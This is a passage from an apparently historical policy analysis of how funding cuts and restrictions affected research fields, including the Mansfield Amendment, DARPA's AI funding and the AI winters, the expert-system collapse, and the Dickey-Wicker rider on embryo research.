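Edinburgh's department used Alvey money to grow from 4 academic staff to 15. Nationally, an official reviewer estimated that the knowledge-based part of the programme had added 150 or 200 professional staff to academic AI. Lam was unimpressed because extra staff are a means of doing research and he wanted to see products. Still, the growth suggests that a funder can rebuild a field fairly quickly if a core of researchers has stayed, although it cannot recover the ten years lost.

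Machine translation had gone through something similar in the United States in 1966, when the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) reviewed it for the National Academy of Sciences. Lighthill cited ALPAC's conclusion that enormous sums had produced very little of use. Accounts of the field commonly blame the ALPAC report for the collapse of American government funding that followed. ALPAC had a more limited task than Lighthill, who judged a whole science. Needham agreed that machine translation had failed as a technology, but he objected to dismissing the research behind it, which had shown early on that a program cannot finish analysing a sentence's grammar before considering its meaning.

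Other funders later took up machine translation. By 1990 the European Commission was developing a system called Systran for its own documents, and companies in Japan were selling translation programs. Systran owed little to AI, according to Lam, and its output still needed human editing, but it conveyed the meaning of official papers reasonably well.

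## A test of military relevance: the Mansfield Amendment, 1969

Officials who apply a relevance test can ignore whether a field is good science, a question Lighthill's readers had to consider about AI, because even excellent research fails the test if it serves some other agency's purpose. The agency must justify each project by a stated purpose, but it keeps its budget and can spend a rejected project's money on another, so its total research spending need not fall. A field loses funding if its projects fail the test more often than those in other fields and no new sponsor takes them on.

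The US Defense Department dropped only about one project in fifteen under the Mansfield Amendment, and ARPA, the main sponsor of AI research, dropped none. Yet histories of AI often give the amendment as a reason the department funded the field less generously in the 1970s.

### The law and its purpose

The amendment was section 203 of U.S. *Public Law 91-121*, which became law on 19 November 1969. The law was an authorisation act, which sets limits and conditions for money that Congress then appropriates in a separate law. It authorised about $7.2 billion for military research, development and testing in the 1970 fiscal year. Section 203 barred the use of "funds authorized to be appropriated by this Act" for any research project or study that lacked "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation". The restriction therefore applied to only one year's funds,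 much as a rider does.

The Harvard Crimson's *Bill in Congress Could Cut Back Research Grants* (1969) called the measure the Fulbright Amendment, after Senator J. William Fulbright of Arkansas, who had introduced it. It came to be known as the Mansfield Amendment, after Mike Mansfield, the Senate majority leader, who defended it in public and later asked Congress's auditors to check that the Pentagon was obeying it.

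Mansfield objected to how much university science depended on the military. According to Physics Today's *Congress Requires Relevance for DOD Research* (1970), he calculated that the Defense Department was about to spend $311 million on basic research of the kind universities do, against $277 million from NSF. He wanted the military figure to fall to a quarter of NSF's by mid-1971. If NSF's spending had stayed level, that would have meant a cut to about $69 million. Mansfield was willing to let civilian agencies make up the difference, but he said a lower total "would not be a national calamity". John Foster, the Pentagon's research director, disputed the comparison because the $311 million included a good deal of applied research, much of it secret.

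The Vietnam War strengthened the complaint. Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* describes how students and scientists in those years challenged military research at conferences and on campuses, and confronted colleagues who advised the Pentagon. Some university researchers welcomed the prospect of less military influence. Others faced an awkward choice, because if they kept a grant by calling their work militarily useful, they might have to defend it to protesters who had been told it was pure science.

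Few people expected the law to change much. Harvard had received $4.2 million in defence contracts the year before, mostly for research with no direct military application, and The Harvard Crimson said most of it would probably survive. Foster's office wrote to Fulbright that the department had long supported only relevant research and would need no new kind of review. Mansfield answered angrily that Congress did not enact "futile gestures". On 2 December David Packard, the deputy secretary of defense, ordered project managers to describe the military purpose of their research in writing and to end any project that had none.

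In April 1970 the House Armed Services Committee warned that the military relevance test was harming research the military would need in five to ten years, and in May the House voted to drop it, as Physics Today's *Confusion Mounts Over Section 203* (1970) reported. Mansfield and others tried to keep it. The result was section 204 of the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 91-441* (1970), which became law on 7 October and required only that a project have, in the secretary of defense's judgment, "a potential relationship to a military function or operation".

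The new section was broader than the old one because it covered money under any act, but its test was far weaker. Almost any work in physics, mathematics or computing has some potential military use, and the head of the department that wanted to fund the work now decided whether it met the test.

### What the Pentagon dropped

GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act Requiring Relationship of Research* (1970), the audit Mansfield requested, is the best record of how the department applied the strict version. It covers the basic research projects of the three armed services and two defence agencies.

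| Agency | Projects reviewed | Projects dropped | Share dropped | 1970 money in dropped projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Army | 1,579 | 64 | 4.1% | $0.4 million |
| Navy | 2,493 | 219 | 8.8% | $4.6 million |
| Air Force | 1,896 | 151 | 8.0% | $3.9 million |
| ARPA | 403 | 0 | 0% | none |
| Defense Atomic Support Agency | 258 | 0 | 0% | none |

The 434 dropped projects accounted for $8.8 million in 1970 funding, about 2% of the $379 million available for basic research that year. The immediate saving was only $2.2 million in cancelled spending plans, because about $6.6 million belonged to projects that already had their funding or to work in the services' own laboratories. The Navy let 157 of its 219 projects run to the end of their contracts.

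The longer-term loss was larger, because the services usually funded projects in yearly instalments. The Air Force had already spent nearly $19 million on 72 projects that accounted for $3.9 million in 1970, and it would probably have kept funding many of them.

The Pentagon did not define "direct and apparent", so the outcome depended heavily on who reviewed each project. In the Navy's general physics programme, the scientific officers who ran the projects rejected five out of 200, and their superiors raised the number to 47. In Air Force astronomy, a special committee rejected 88 projects, but the official in charge of laboratories reinstated 73 because he thought the committee knew too little astronomy to see its uses in communications and surveillance.

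Military officials told GAO that nearly any project could pass the test if its manager chose the right phrases. The Navy's reviewers had a category for projects whose title or stated aims failed the test but could pass after a rewrite. Donald MacArthur, one of Foster's deputies, told Physics Today that linking a project to a military function in one step was often very difficult, but "I could show it in three steps".

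Rewording could not save some projects. The Navy dropped animal experiments on diet and tooth decay, which it had funded for 14 years, because most sailors left the service too soon to benefit. The Air Force gave up a study of migrating swans around Chesapeake Bay that was meant to prevent collisions with aircraft. The Army stopped paying for work on Riemann surfaces, a topic in pure mathematics, which it had supported for 16 years although its own laboratories saw no direct use for it. The cuts were deepest in nuclear physics, where the Air Force dropped 26 of its 27 projects and the Navy decided to close its programmes in fundamental and elementary particle physics.

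But the Pentagon had to cut its budget for basic and applied research by 13% to 15% that year anyway, and MacArthur expected the relevance test to account for less than that. Grant Hansen, the Air Force's assistant secretary for research, told Physics Today that the budget had caused the Air Force's cuts and that section 203 mainly determined which programmes were cut. On his account, the Air Force would have made cuts of about the same size without the amendment, but more of them would have been in other subjects.

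Officials also went further than the statute required. The Air Force used the test to stop some projects funded with money from earlier years, which section 203 did not cover. In another audit, GAO found that the Air Force Office of Scientific Research had dropped 115 projects, a tenth of those active, even though the deputy secretary said the law had not changed the department's policy.

### What moved to the National Science Foundation

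MacArthur said the Pentagon would ask NSF or another civilian agency to take over good projects that failed the test and would cancel poor ones. NSF could have absorbed the formally dropped projects fairly easily, since their $8.8 million was about 3% of the $277 million in Mansfield's comparison. Replacing all military funding would have been much harder. By MacArthur's count, the Defense Department spent about $39 million on basic physics in 1969 and NSF spent about $32 million, so NSF would have had to more than double its physics budget to take over all of the military's share.

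According to GAO, NSF's budget request for 1971 included an increase to help it continue good projects that the Pentagon and other agencies had given up. GAO did not give the amount, and the request did not guarantee that Congress would provide the money. In October 1970, in the section after the softened test, Congress stated its opinion that a larger share of support for basic research should come through NSF, but the statement provided no funding.

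Some scientists had other possible sources of funding. NIH already supported the researcher whose rabies vaccine project the Air Force dropped, and NSF funded work similar to a Navy study of radio stars. But in June 1970 it was still unclear whether the affected laboratories would find new sponsors, and the Navy and Air Force planned to leave their equipment in place until they knew. It was a bad time to look for a sponsor because civilian agencies faced budget cuts of their own.

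AI researchers had less reason than physicists to expect NSF to take over their funding. The foundation had no directorate for computer science in the 1950s and 1960s and made few grants for computing research, according to *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, a history of AI in the 1970s published in Communications of the ACM. If ARPA had dropped its AI projects in 1970, there would have been no civilian programme of similar size to move them to.

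### ARPA's money for AI

American AI research consisted of small projects until 1962, when ARPA opened its Information Processing Techniques Office. The office's first head, J.C.R. Licklider, thought AI would help commanders control their forces. He and his successors gave large awards to MIT, what became Carnegie Mellon University and, after 1963, Stanford. At MIT, a project on shared computing spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives, according to the National Research Council.

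ARPA made these awards without formal competition and didn't require particular results. The people involved knew each other well. Licklider had taught at MIT before he funded it, and he later returned there to run the project he had funded, then went back to ARPA to run the office again. Communications of the ACM calls the arrangement "a little too cozy by modern standards" but credits it with spectacular results in networking and computer graphics. This arrangement gave AI researchers great freedom as long as sympathetic officials ran the office.

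When section 203 took effect, ARPA's managers had to name at least one military application for each project, and sometimes their contractors helped with the wording. All 403 projects passed, but GAO doubted several of them, including a $9.6 million effort at two universities to build computer tools for behavioural scientists. ARPA justified the tools by listing possible military uses, such as mapping harbour depths, managing spare parts and finding out why a few fighter pilots in the Korean War shot down so many aircraft. The auditors thought NSF was a more suitable sponsor. The case suggests that AI was fairly safe from a relevance test because a method that people can use for almost anything also has military uses.

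The National Research Council found that ARPA's AI funding for MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon did not "cease or even diminish much" in these years. The Council's yearly figures start in 1984, when DARPA spent $21.6 million on basic AI research and $56 million on applied work, so they do not show the size of any dip in the 1970s.

The money did come with less freedom than before. Lawrence Roberts, who took over the computing office in 1969, gave AI a formal programme with its own line in the budget. Managers then had to defend that line inside the Pentagon and before Congress, and they asked researchers for more interim reports and more tangible results. After the Lighthill report, the Defense Department set up a panel to examine AI work at DARPA (as ARPA had become in 1972). The panel, which included some leading AI researchers, raised several of the same doubts as the report.

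The panel's work informed George Heilmeier, a former research manager at the electronics company RCA, who became DARPA's director in 1975 and pressed AI researchers for military applications. The agency moved money from robotics to work with a defined mission. This hurt the Stanford Research Institute, which was separate from the university and had built much of its AI programme around a mobile robot called Shakey. Its researchers had made lasting advances in planning and machine vision, but these were not what DARPA now wanted.

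### Why military support changed

Communications of the ACM dates the law to 1973 and describes it as a restriction on ARPA. The statute dates from 1969, and section 203 applied to the whole Defense Department without singling out ARPA. The wrong date puts the law in the same year as the Lighthill report and shortly before Heilmeier's arrival, which makes the three look like a single setback. Congress had replaced the strict test with a weaker one more than four years before Heilmeier became director. The weaker test did not require him to demand quick applications, so that policy was largely his own choice and his superiors'.

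ARPA had also begun to change before Congress acted. Its director told a House committee that he and his deputy had reviewed every project in late 1967 and early 1968 and steered the agency towards defence work. He said that section 203 mainly added a written justification for each project. The committee oversaw military spending, so he had an obvious reason to say that his agency was already doing what Congress wanted. Still, if true, his account would help explain why ARPA found nothing to drop in 1970, though so would ARPA's generous reading of the law.

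The National Research Council gives the amendment more weight, calling it the most important of the outside pressures on AI funding and writing that military support for some basic research declined swiftly as a result. Its history relies largely on published accounts and interviews with leaders of AI research centres, and makes little use of the funding agencies' records. Those leaders knew at first hand how much more they had to justify their work, but they were less able to separate the law's effect from that of a shrinking budget.

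GAO's audit relied on agency files and ended in June 1970, too early to record the proposals that scientists stopped writing or managers discouraged. The amendment's indirect effect could therefore have been much larger than the 2% of basic research money that the services formally disqualified. The amendment probably made military managers more cautious and gave later directors an argument for demanding practical applications. In physics, the budget cut seems to have caused most of the damage, and the amendment to have determined where it fell. In AI, the choices of ARPA's managers and their disappointment with results seem to have mattered more than either the cut or the amendment.

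### The end of the speech understanding programme

The amendment did not prevent ARPA from making large new commitments to AI. In 1971, after it had passed, Roberts started an ambitious programme to build a computer that could understand continuous speech, against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. The programme had $3 million a year for five years, and he intended to follow it with another five-year project.

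Roberts first proposed a vocabulary of 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers, who included Licklider and the AI pioneer Allen Newell, recommended 1,000 words on a restricted subject, spoken by a limited number of people in a quiet room. ARPA gave major contracts to five groups. Five years later, Carnegie Mellon demonstrated two systems and the research company Bolt, Beranek and Newman demonstrated one. The Stanford Research Institute and a partner company had built another, but nobody tested it.

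Carnegie Mellon's HARPY came closest to the target and may have exceeded it. But ARPA and the researchers had not settled the details of the tests at the start, and now disagreed about what the results meant. Some of the agency's managers concluded that the programme had failed. DARPA ended it without funding the second five years. At the old rate, those would have cost $15 million, well above the $8.8 million total for all the projects the services had dropped under section 203, though adjusting for inflation would narrow the gap.

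The amendment probably does not explain this decision, since a machine that understands speech has obvious military uses. The managers made it because they thought the systems had missed their target. A more detailed agreement about testing might have saved the programme, or at least made its failure harder to dispute. DARPA seems to have learned this, because when it resumed large-scale funding of speech research in 1984, as part of a new computing programme, its managers and researchers agreed on the evaluation methods in advance.

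Private money paid for part of the work in between. IBM continued its own research on continuous speech, and in 1975 it hired James and Janet Baker, who had developed a statistical approach at Carnegie Mellon during the ARPA programme. Their system at IBM could recognise 1,000 words but took about an hour to decode a sentence. The Bakers left in 1979 because they thought IBM was too slow to sell simpler products, and in 1982 they founded Dragon Systems. The company supported itself through custom projects, early products and government contracts, including a series from DARPA that began in 1986. In 1997 it released a dictation program with a vocabulary of 23,000 words, which the National Research Council traces directly to the work at Carnegie Mellon between 1971 and 1975.

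## Whether funding cuts caused the AI winters

Popular histories of AI often treat the Lighthill report and DARPA's demand for military applications as one event, the first "AI winter". AI winters are periods when funding for the field and interest in it fall sharply, and they are usually dated 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 1993. Senator (2026) gives a recent version of the standard account in *Implications for AI Research*. In the 1970s, logic-based programs could not cope with the richness of real problems, and support fell away. Optimism returned around 1980 with expert systems, but by the late 1980s these had proved brittle and expensive, and research funding and commercial investment both fell.

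In this account, the disappointment came before the cuts, which makes AI harder to use as evidence of what defunding does. If funders leave a field because it has stalled, the field will look slow afterwards whether or not their money would have helped. Slow progress may have caused the cuts that people blame for it, a problem known as reverse causation.

### A warning from the boom years

AI researchers were already using the term "AI Winter" in 1984, during a boom. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) is the transcript of a panel at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. Drew McDermott of Yale University opened the panel by describing a worst case. Within five years, DARPA's new computing programme would collapse, Japan's government would give up on computing, every start-up would fail, and nobody would be able to get funding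 for anything connected with AI. Researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. Some people called this scenario the "AI Winter", after nuclear winter. McDermott thought even a milder version was unlikely.

The panellists disagreed about whether disappointment would lead to cuts. Roger Schank, also of Yale, expected the trouble to start in large companies, which were setting up AI groups with barely trained staff. When the groups produced little, company presidents would complain to senior defence officials, and research funding would fall. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon doubted this, because he thought customers who got a useful program would lower their expectations and keep paying, even if it was less impressive than they had hoped. Ron Ohlander of DARPA predicted many failures and a shakeout among the companies, but expected government funding to last because it tends to continue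 once started.

Schank also told the audience that a DARPA official had complained to him about having more money for science than scientists to spend it on. Companies were hiring AI researchers to develop products. If the official was right, the field was short of people at the height of the boom, and a larger research budget would have bought little extra research.

### Whether the 1970s had a winter

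Thomas Haigh, a historian of computing, argues in Communications of the ACM that the first winter never happened. His main evidence is the growth of the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists. The group had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by mid-1978, near the end of the supposed winter. The ACM as a whole grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978, so the general growth of computing does not explain the increase.

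Nearly 1,000 people registered for the international AI conference in 1977. The phrase "artificial intelligence" also became steadily more common in English-language books through the 1970s, although its use had stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period histories usually describe as a golden age.

The teaching of AI also spread during the 1970s and 1980s. *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, in Communications of the ACM, counts seven AI textbooks published between 1971 and 1977. The ACM's 1968 model curriculum included one AI course out of 22, recommended only for master's students and for undergraduates concentrating on theory. The 1978 version recommended an AI elective and added Lisp, the main AI programming language, to a core course. By 1988 an ACM task force listed AI and robotics among the nine core areas of computer science.

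One objection is that membership measures interest, while a winter is supposed to be a shortage of research money. An engineer could join the group to read its newsletter without doing any research. The group's bulletin later described part of the AI community as people in other fields who thought AI might be relevant to their work. Haigh concedes that the few laboratories with large DARPA contracts may have suffered. He suggests that their troubles came to represent the whole field's because their researchers gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs.

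The budget figures give some support to the laboratories' complaint. Roland and Shiman (2002) report in *Strategic Computing* that DARPA's funding, after inflation, fell steadily from 1970 to 1976 and was still below its 1970 level in 1979. DARPA commissioned their history but withdrew its support before they had finished, and they never got complete access to its records. In the early 1970s, DARPA's computing office spent about 60% of its money on basic research and the rest on applied research. In the second half of the decade those shares roughly reversed, while the office's total budget stagnated under George Heilmeier, who left in 1977. On those figures, basic computing research lost about a third of its money before adjusting for inflation.

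But these figures cover all of the office's computing research and do not show what any one laboratory received. They are compatible with the National Research Council's finding that AI funding at the three leading universities held up, if the laboratories there kept most of it by taking on applied work. Roland and Shiman note that AI funding moved from the budget category for research to "exploratory development". A laboratory that kept its funding this way would have lost freedom more than income, and its leaders may well have remembered that as a cut.

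To settle the question, historians would need yearly figures from about 1969 to 1980 for each laboratory's inflation-adjusted AI spending, the researchers and doctoral students it paid, and the work they published. If money and staff fell at the leading laboratories but rose across the field, Haigh would be right about AI as a whole and the memoirs would be right about their authors' own laboratories. If money and staff fell across the field while membership nearly tripled, AI research would have had a winter in the 1970s despite growing enthusiasm. Haigh calls his figures a first step and names similar measures, such as course enrolments and the number of researchers.

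The evidence so far counts against a general AI winter, but there may have been a difficult period at a handful of American laboratories and, after the Lighthill report, in Britain.

### DARPA's Strategic Computing programme

The late 1980s are a stronger case, because both public and commercial money clearly fell. The key public programme was Strategic Computing, which DARPA began in 1983 and spent an extra $1 billion on over ten years. DARPA planned to develop better chips, parallel computers (machines with many processors working at once), AI software and military applications together, so that progress in each would help the others. The first applications were a self-driving land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a planning system for naval commanders.

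Fear of Japanese competition helped win US government funding for computing. Japan had begun its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982, partly to let people use computers in ordinary language. Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford professor who had pioneered expert systems, led a campaign warning that Japan would overtake the United States in computing unless the US government invested heavily.

Strategic Computing never received as much as DARPA had planned, according to Roland and Shiman.

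| Fiscal year | Original plan | Allocation |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $95 million | $68.2 million |
| 1986 | $150 million | $116 million |
| 1987 | $150 million | $102.3 million |
| 1988 | $150 million | $132 million |
| 1990 | $150 million | under $100 million |

The early shortfalls had little to do with how well AI was doing. The 1985 shortfall arose mainly because DARPA handed some chip research to President Reagan's missile defence programme. In 1986 Congress reduced military research spending, and the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, a law meant to balance the federal budget, brought further automatic cuts. Reagan exempted missile defence and military personnel, so other defence programmes lost more. DARPA's leaders, who were more interested in weapons, then took 62% of the agency's cuts from its two computing offices. But they also had some doubts about the AI work, and the acting director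 thought the agency was already funding too much computer vision research.

AI funding fell relatively little in this round of cuts. The programme's AI budget for 1986 fell from $21.5 million to $19.8 million, about 8%, and rose to $22.9 million the next year. The budget for parallel computers fell from nearly $40 million to less than $25 million.

The cuts aimed at AI came after Jacob Schwartz, a mathematician from New York University, took over DARPA's computing office in late 1987. The office's funding for AI and robotics, including basic research and Strategic Computing, fell from $47 million in 1987 to less than $31 million by 1989. Funding for expert systems dropped from $5.2 million in 1988 to $3 million in 1990.

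Schwartz believed that AI was possible in principle but that its methods did not scale, so a program that handled a small problem well would fail on a much larger one. He thought the field needed new ideas, which a crash programme could not produce. He compared the work to rowing to the moon, which no number of extra rowers would make possible. He considered his budget tiny compared with industry's, so he preferred to back technologies that were already advancing quickly, and he thought parallel computing was the best of these.

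Researchers at Carnegie Mellon disputed Schwartz's judgement. They prepared figures on three years of progress in speech recognition, autonomous driving and language processing, but Schwartz told them he saw no improvement and, when asked what he meant, said he saw no new ideas. Their speech system's vocabulary had grown from 250 words in January 1986 to 1,000 words in 1987, with 95% accuracy, although it took ten times as long to process a sentence as the speaker took to say it. Whether AI was progressing slowly depended partly on whether one counted better performance or new ideas.

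Schwartz cut some AI projects and expanded others. DARPA abandoned the self-driving land vehicle at the end of 1987, but he increased funding for Carnegie Mellon's experimental vehicle and for speech recognition, and started new programmes in machine learning and neural modelling. Craig Fields, who became DARPA's director in 1989, restored much of the basic AI funding for 1991.

DARPA published no annual report on Strategic Computing after 1988, and by 1993 the program had disappeared from the agency's budget. DARPA moved the program's parallel computing work into a new high-performance computing initiative, which attracted far more money from Congress. The new initiative aimed at fast numerical calculation and dropped the goal of machine intelligence.

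### The collapse of the expert-system business

Companies had their own reasons to give up on AI. Senator cites estimates that companies invested around $1 billion in expert systems in 1985 alone. The best-known success was a program that the Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC) used to work out which parts a customer's computer order required. Its first version had 480 rules, and DEC claimed that this system and a related one saved it more than $40 million a year.

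Businesses had bought expert systems to replace scarce experts, but the systems could not learn, so somebody had to keep rewriting the rules as products and procedures changed. Communications of the ACM reports that by 1989 DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems. Few companies could afford that, particularly as a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up wages.

Many software firms also sold "shells", programs that could reason from rules but came with none. But customers wanted systems that already contained knowledge of their own industry, because collecting that knowledge was the main expense. Even a good system might save little. A program that diagnosed illnesses, for example, helped with only a small part of a doctor's job.

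The companies that made Lisp machines, workstations designed to run AI programs, faced competition from general-purpose workstations. These machines, from firms such as Sun, sold to many more customers, cost far less, and soon ran AI software well enough. A Lisp-machine company could have lost its market to them even if expert systems had succeeded.

Federal cuts are unlikely to have caused this collapse. The $2.2 million that DARPA cut from expert systems between 1988 and 1990 was tiny compared with a billion dollars of commercial investment. DARPA was paying two of the leading software firms, Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, to develop new tools, so the cuts may have hurt them directly. But the industry's main difficulty was that customers did not find the products worth their cost. Relational databases also came out of research laboratories and reached the market through start-ups in the same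 period, but they sold very well because companies could use them for almost any kind of record.

The end of the 1980s was less severe than McDermott's worst case, although Communications of the ACM describes it as that worst case come true. DARPA's AI budget fell by about a third and then partly recovered. Japan's government kept the Fifth Generation project going until 1992, the end of its planned ten years, so its closure cannot have prompted the American cuts. According to Senator, two of the four best-known expert-system start-ups lasted until larger companies bought them in the late 1990s, and the other two survived into the next century.

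### Research under other names

The slump in universities was slower and longer. Haigh writes in *Between the Booms*, published in Communications of the ACM, that grants became harder to get, which left fewer openings for graduate students and postdoctoral researchers. He has seen no evidence that universities dropped AI courses or that many established professors left the field. Combined attendance at AI conferences fell sharply after 1986, reached its lowest point around 1999 and fully recovered only in the early 2010s.

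Some of the decline was a change of label. Companies kept writing programs that applied rules, but in the 1990s they called the rules "business logic", and database companies such as Oracle built rule processing into their products. Researchers avoided the term AI in their proposals. Haigh observes in the lecture slides *Artificial Intelligence* that whether people called a project AI depended more on who was doing it and who was paying than on its techniques. Counts of the term in books had fallen to less than a third of their peak by 2010, but because of this relabelling they exaggerate how much research stopped.

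Some of the most important work had never been called AI. From the 1970s, IBM researchers under Fred Jelinek treated speech recognition as a statistical problem, and IBM did not regard their work as AI. Their system learned from a large body of text which words tend to follow which, and used those probabilities to guess what a speaker had said. Much of the text came from 100 million words of legal documents that IBM had digitized while defending itself against antitrust cases. By 1984 the system could transcribe speech from a vocabulary of 5,000 words, although a mainframe had to run overnight to process each sentence. By about 1992 similar statistical methods had displaced hand-written rules in research on language processing.

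Neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strength of connections between simple units, also developed mostly outside the leading AI departments. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed how to train networks with several layers. Hinton soon moved from Carnegie Mellon to Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists working on missile defence. Bell Labs, the research arm of a telephone company, trained networks to read handwritten digits, and by 1996 banks could buy cheque-reading machines that used such networks. Researchers usually called this work machine learning or pattern recognition.

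IBM's statistical work and the 1986 training method both came before the crash, so the winter did not cause these advances. The loss of faith in rule-based AI may still have helped them afterwards by making researchers more willing to try other approaches.

The slump was not worldwide either. In South Korea, AI publications and funding rose steadily through the late 1980s and early 1990s, according to research cited in Communications of the ACM. Most English-language histories describe AI as a largely American and British project, so they may present a slump in two countries as a slump in the whole field.

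### Slow progress as cause and effect

In the late 1980s, slow progress caused most of the cuts that were specific to AI. Schwartz cut AI funding because he thought the field's methods had reached their limit, and companies stopped buying expert systems because the systems cost too much to maintain.

The 1986 cuts allow a rough test of the opposite claim, since their main causes lay outside AI. Parallel computing lost more than a third of its budget and AI lost 8%, so parallel computing should have fared worse if money had been the chief limit on progress. Yet two years later, Schwartz thought parallel computing was the field advancing fastest. The comparison is imperfect because the missile defence programme gave DARPA's parallel computing work $15.2 million in 1987, roughly what it had lost the year before. But Schwartz was disappointed with AI even though its budget had barely shrunk.

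AI researchers may have lost more in 1986 than their own budget shows. The team building the land vehicle never received the parallel computers it had expected, and Carnegie Mellon got one experimental vehicle instead of the five it had planned for. Roland and Shiman report that some insiders blamed the cuts for the programme's failure to achieve more. If they were right, a cut made for unrelated reasons slowed AI, and the slow progress then gave Schwartz a reason to cut it again. The cuts may explain some weak demonstrations, but they do not explain the failure to scale, because AI programs still could not handle problems of anything like human complexity when much faster computers did arrive.

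Some obstacles were mathematical and would have existed at any level of funding. In the 1970s researchers found that many central problems in AI, including planning and reasoning, were "NP-complete" or harder, meaning that no known method avoids a combinatorial explosion in every case. More money could have paid for better shortcuts, but researchers would still have had to find a separate one for each kind of problem.

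A larger AI budget in 1988 also probably would not have gone to the methods that later succeeded. The leading departments worked mainly on hand-written rules, and the textbooks of the 1980s either omitted neural networks or covered them in a dismissive sentence or two. Neural networks also needed far more computing power and data than anyone had then. With full funding through the 1990s, American laboratories might only have built better expert systems.

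The cuts probably did most harm by prolonging the slump, since fewer grants meant fewer students. No one knows how much sooner AI would have recovered with steady funding, because much of the work that revived it was going on elsewhere. The two winters also do not show how much a government could slow AI by cutting funding while sponsors were satisfied with the field's progress, because in both cases the sponsors were already disappointed.

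## A ban on one use of federal money: the Dickey-Wicker rider on embryo research

The officials who cut AI funding in the 1970s and 1980s had mostly lost confidence in the work. In contrast, Congress refused on moral grounds to fund research on human embryos, even though panels advising NIH thought the science was worth funding. Embryo research can therefore show what happens when a government will not fund a field that scientists and private sponsors still believe in.

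### IVF without federal money

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) joins egg and sperm outside the body and places an embryo in the womb. Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, date the first American limits on federal money for research on fetuses and embryos to 1973, five years before the first IVF birth. The limits did not apply to private money. From 1975, federal rules required an ethics board to review any IVF project before the government could fund it. The board concluded in 1979 that some of this research would be ethically acceptable, but the government let the board lapse in 1980 and never appointed another. No project could then pass review, so for more than a decade the government funded no IVF research, even though no statute forbade it.

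American doctors offered IVF without federal funding. The first IVF baby was born in England in 1978, and the first American one was born in 1981 after treatment at a clinic in Norfolk, Virginia. By the early 2020s, IVF accounted for more than 2% of American births. Patients would pay thousands of dollars for a chance of a child, so clinics could grow without grants. They had less reason to pay for research that would not soon improve their results, such as basic studies of how embryos develop. The lack of federal money probably held back knowledge about embryos more than it held back IVF treatment.

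Scientists tried several times to get the money restored. In the late 1980s an NIH panel voted overwhelmingly to fund research with fetal tissue and embryos, but Louis Sullivan, the health secretary, rejected its advice. In 1993 Congress removed the requirement for an ethics board, and NIH set up a new panel to decide which embryo research deserved support. In September 1994 the panel recommended funding research on embryos left over from fertility treatment, if the donors consented, and also approved creating embryos for research. President Clinton immediately rejected funding the creation of embryos but did not rule out funding research on leftover ones. Congress then barred funding for that research too, before NIH had awarded any grants for it.

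### What the rider forbids

Two Republican congressmen, Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi, wrote the amendment. (Dickey also gave his name to a 1996 rider on firearm research.) The House Appropriations Committee approved it in 1995 as part of a larger spending bill, and the full House never voted on it separately. The bill reached the floor on 25 January 1996, less than three weeks after the second of two government shutdowns, and the House debated the whole bill for one hour. According to Kearl, the next day the Senate passed it by 82 votes to 8 and Clinton signed it. To vote against the amendment, members of Congress who supported embryo research would have had to vote against a bill that kept the government open.

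The current version is section 508 of the spending law signed on 3 February 2026, which NIH's *Notice of Legislative Mandates in Effect for FY 2026* (2026) reproduces. It bars two uses of the law's money. One is "the creation of a human embryo or embryos for research purposes". The other is research in which embryos are "destroyed, discarded, or knowingly subjected to risk of injury or death" beyond what federal rules permit for a fetus in the womb. The definition of an embryo is broad. It covers organisms made from human eggs, sperm or ordinary body cells "by fertilization, parthenogenesis, cloning, or any other means". (Parthenogenesis is the development of an egg that no sperm has fertilised.)

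The rider applies only to money in the act that funds the departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education. It does not cover NSF or the Defense Department, which are funded by other bills. This makes little difference in practice, because NIH is part of the health department and is the main federal sponsor of this kind of biology.

Congress has kept renewing the rider under presidents and majorities of both parties. The 2026 law covered spending up to 30 September. A stopgap law has since kept spending largely at 2026 levels and runs until 11 December, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026). Stopgap laws normally carry over the previous year's conditions. Supporters can keep an established rider by leaving last year's text unchanged, so its opponents have to start the fight to remove it.

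### Deriving cells and using them

An embryonic stem cell can develop into any of the body's more than 200 cell types, and it can keep dividing in a laboratory dish. Biologists call the descendants of one embryo's cells a line. Obtaining a new line, which they call derivation, normally destroys the embryo. A laboratory can then grow the cells for years and send samples to colleagues worldwide without using another embryo. This difference between deriving a line and using it is central to the rider's legal history.

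Biologists derived the first embryonic stem cell lines from mice in 1981. James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin later derived them from monkeys and, in 1998, from human embryos. The rider prevented NIH from paying for the human work, so Thomson used money from Geron, a biotechnology company. The rider failed to prevent the discovery because it required only one capable laboratory and one willing sponsor. Federal money might have brought it sooner, since 17 years passed between the mouse and human lines, but very few laboratories anywhere could do the work. Apart from Thomson's, the leading groups were in Israel, Australia, Singapore and Britain, and none had derived human lines before he did.

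In January 1999 Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, concluded that NIH could fund other scientists to use Thomson's cells, because the rider defined an embryo as an organism and a line of stem cells is not one. Later experiments on cells derived with private money would destroy no embryo. NIH published guidelines on this basis in August 2000, invited proposals and planned to judge them in March 2001. The new Bush administration put the plan on hold before NIH had made any grants.

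On 9 August 2001 President George W. Bush announced a compromise under which NIH could fund research on stem cell lines that already existed on that date, which officials put at about 60, but not on any derived later. The cut-off kept federal money from encouraging anyone to destroy more embryos. Opponents of embryo research disliked the compromise because it rewarded past destruction, and scientists wanted newer lines. Many of the approved lines were hard to get or to grow. Most had also been in contact with mouse cells, which made them poorly suited to treating patients.

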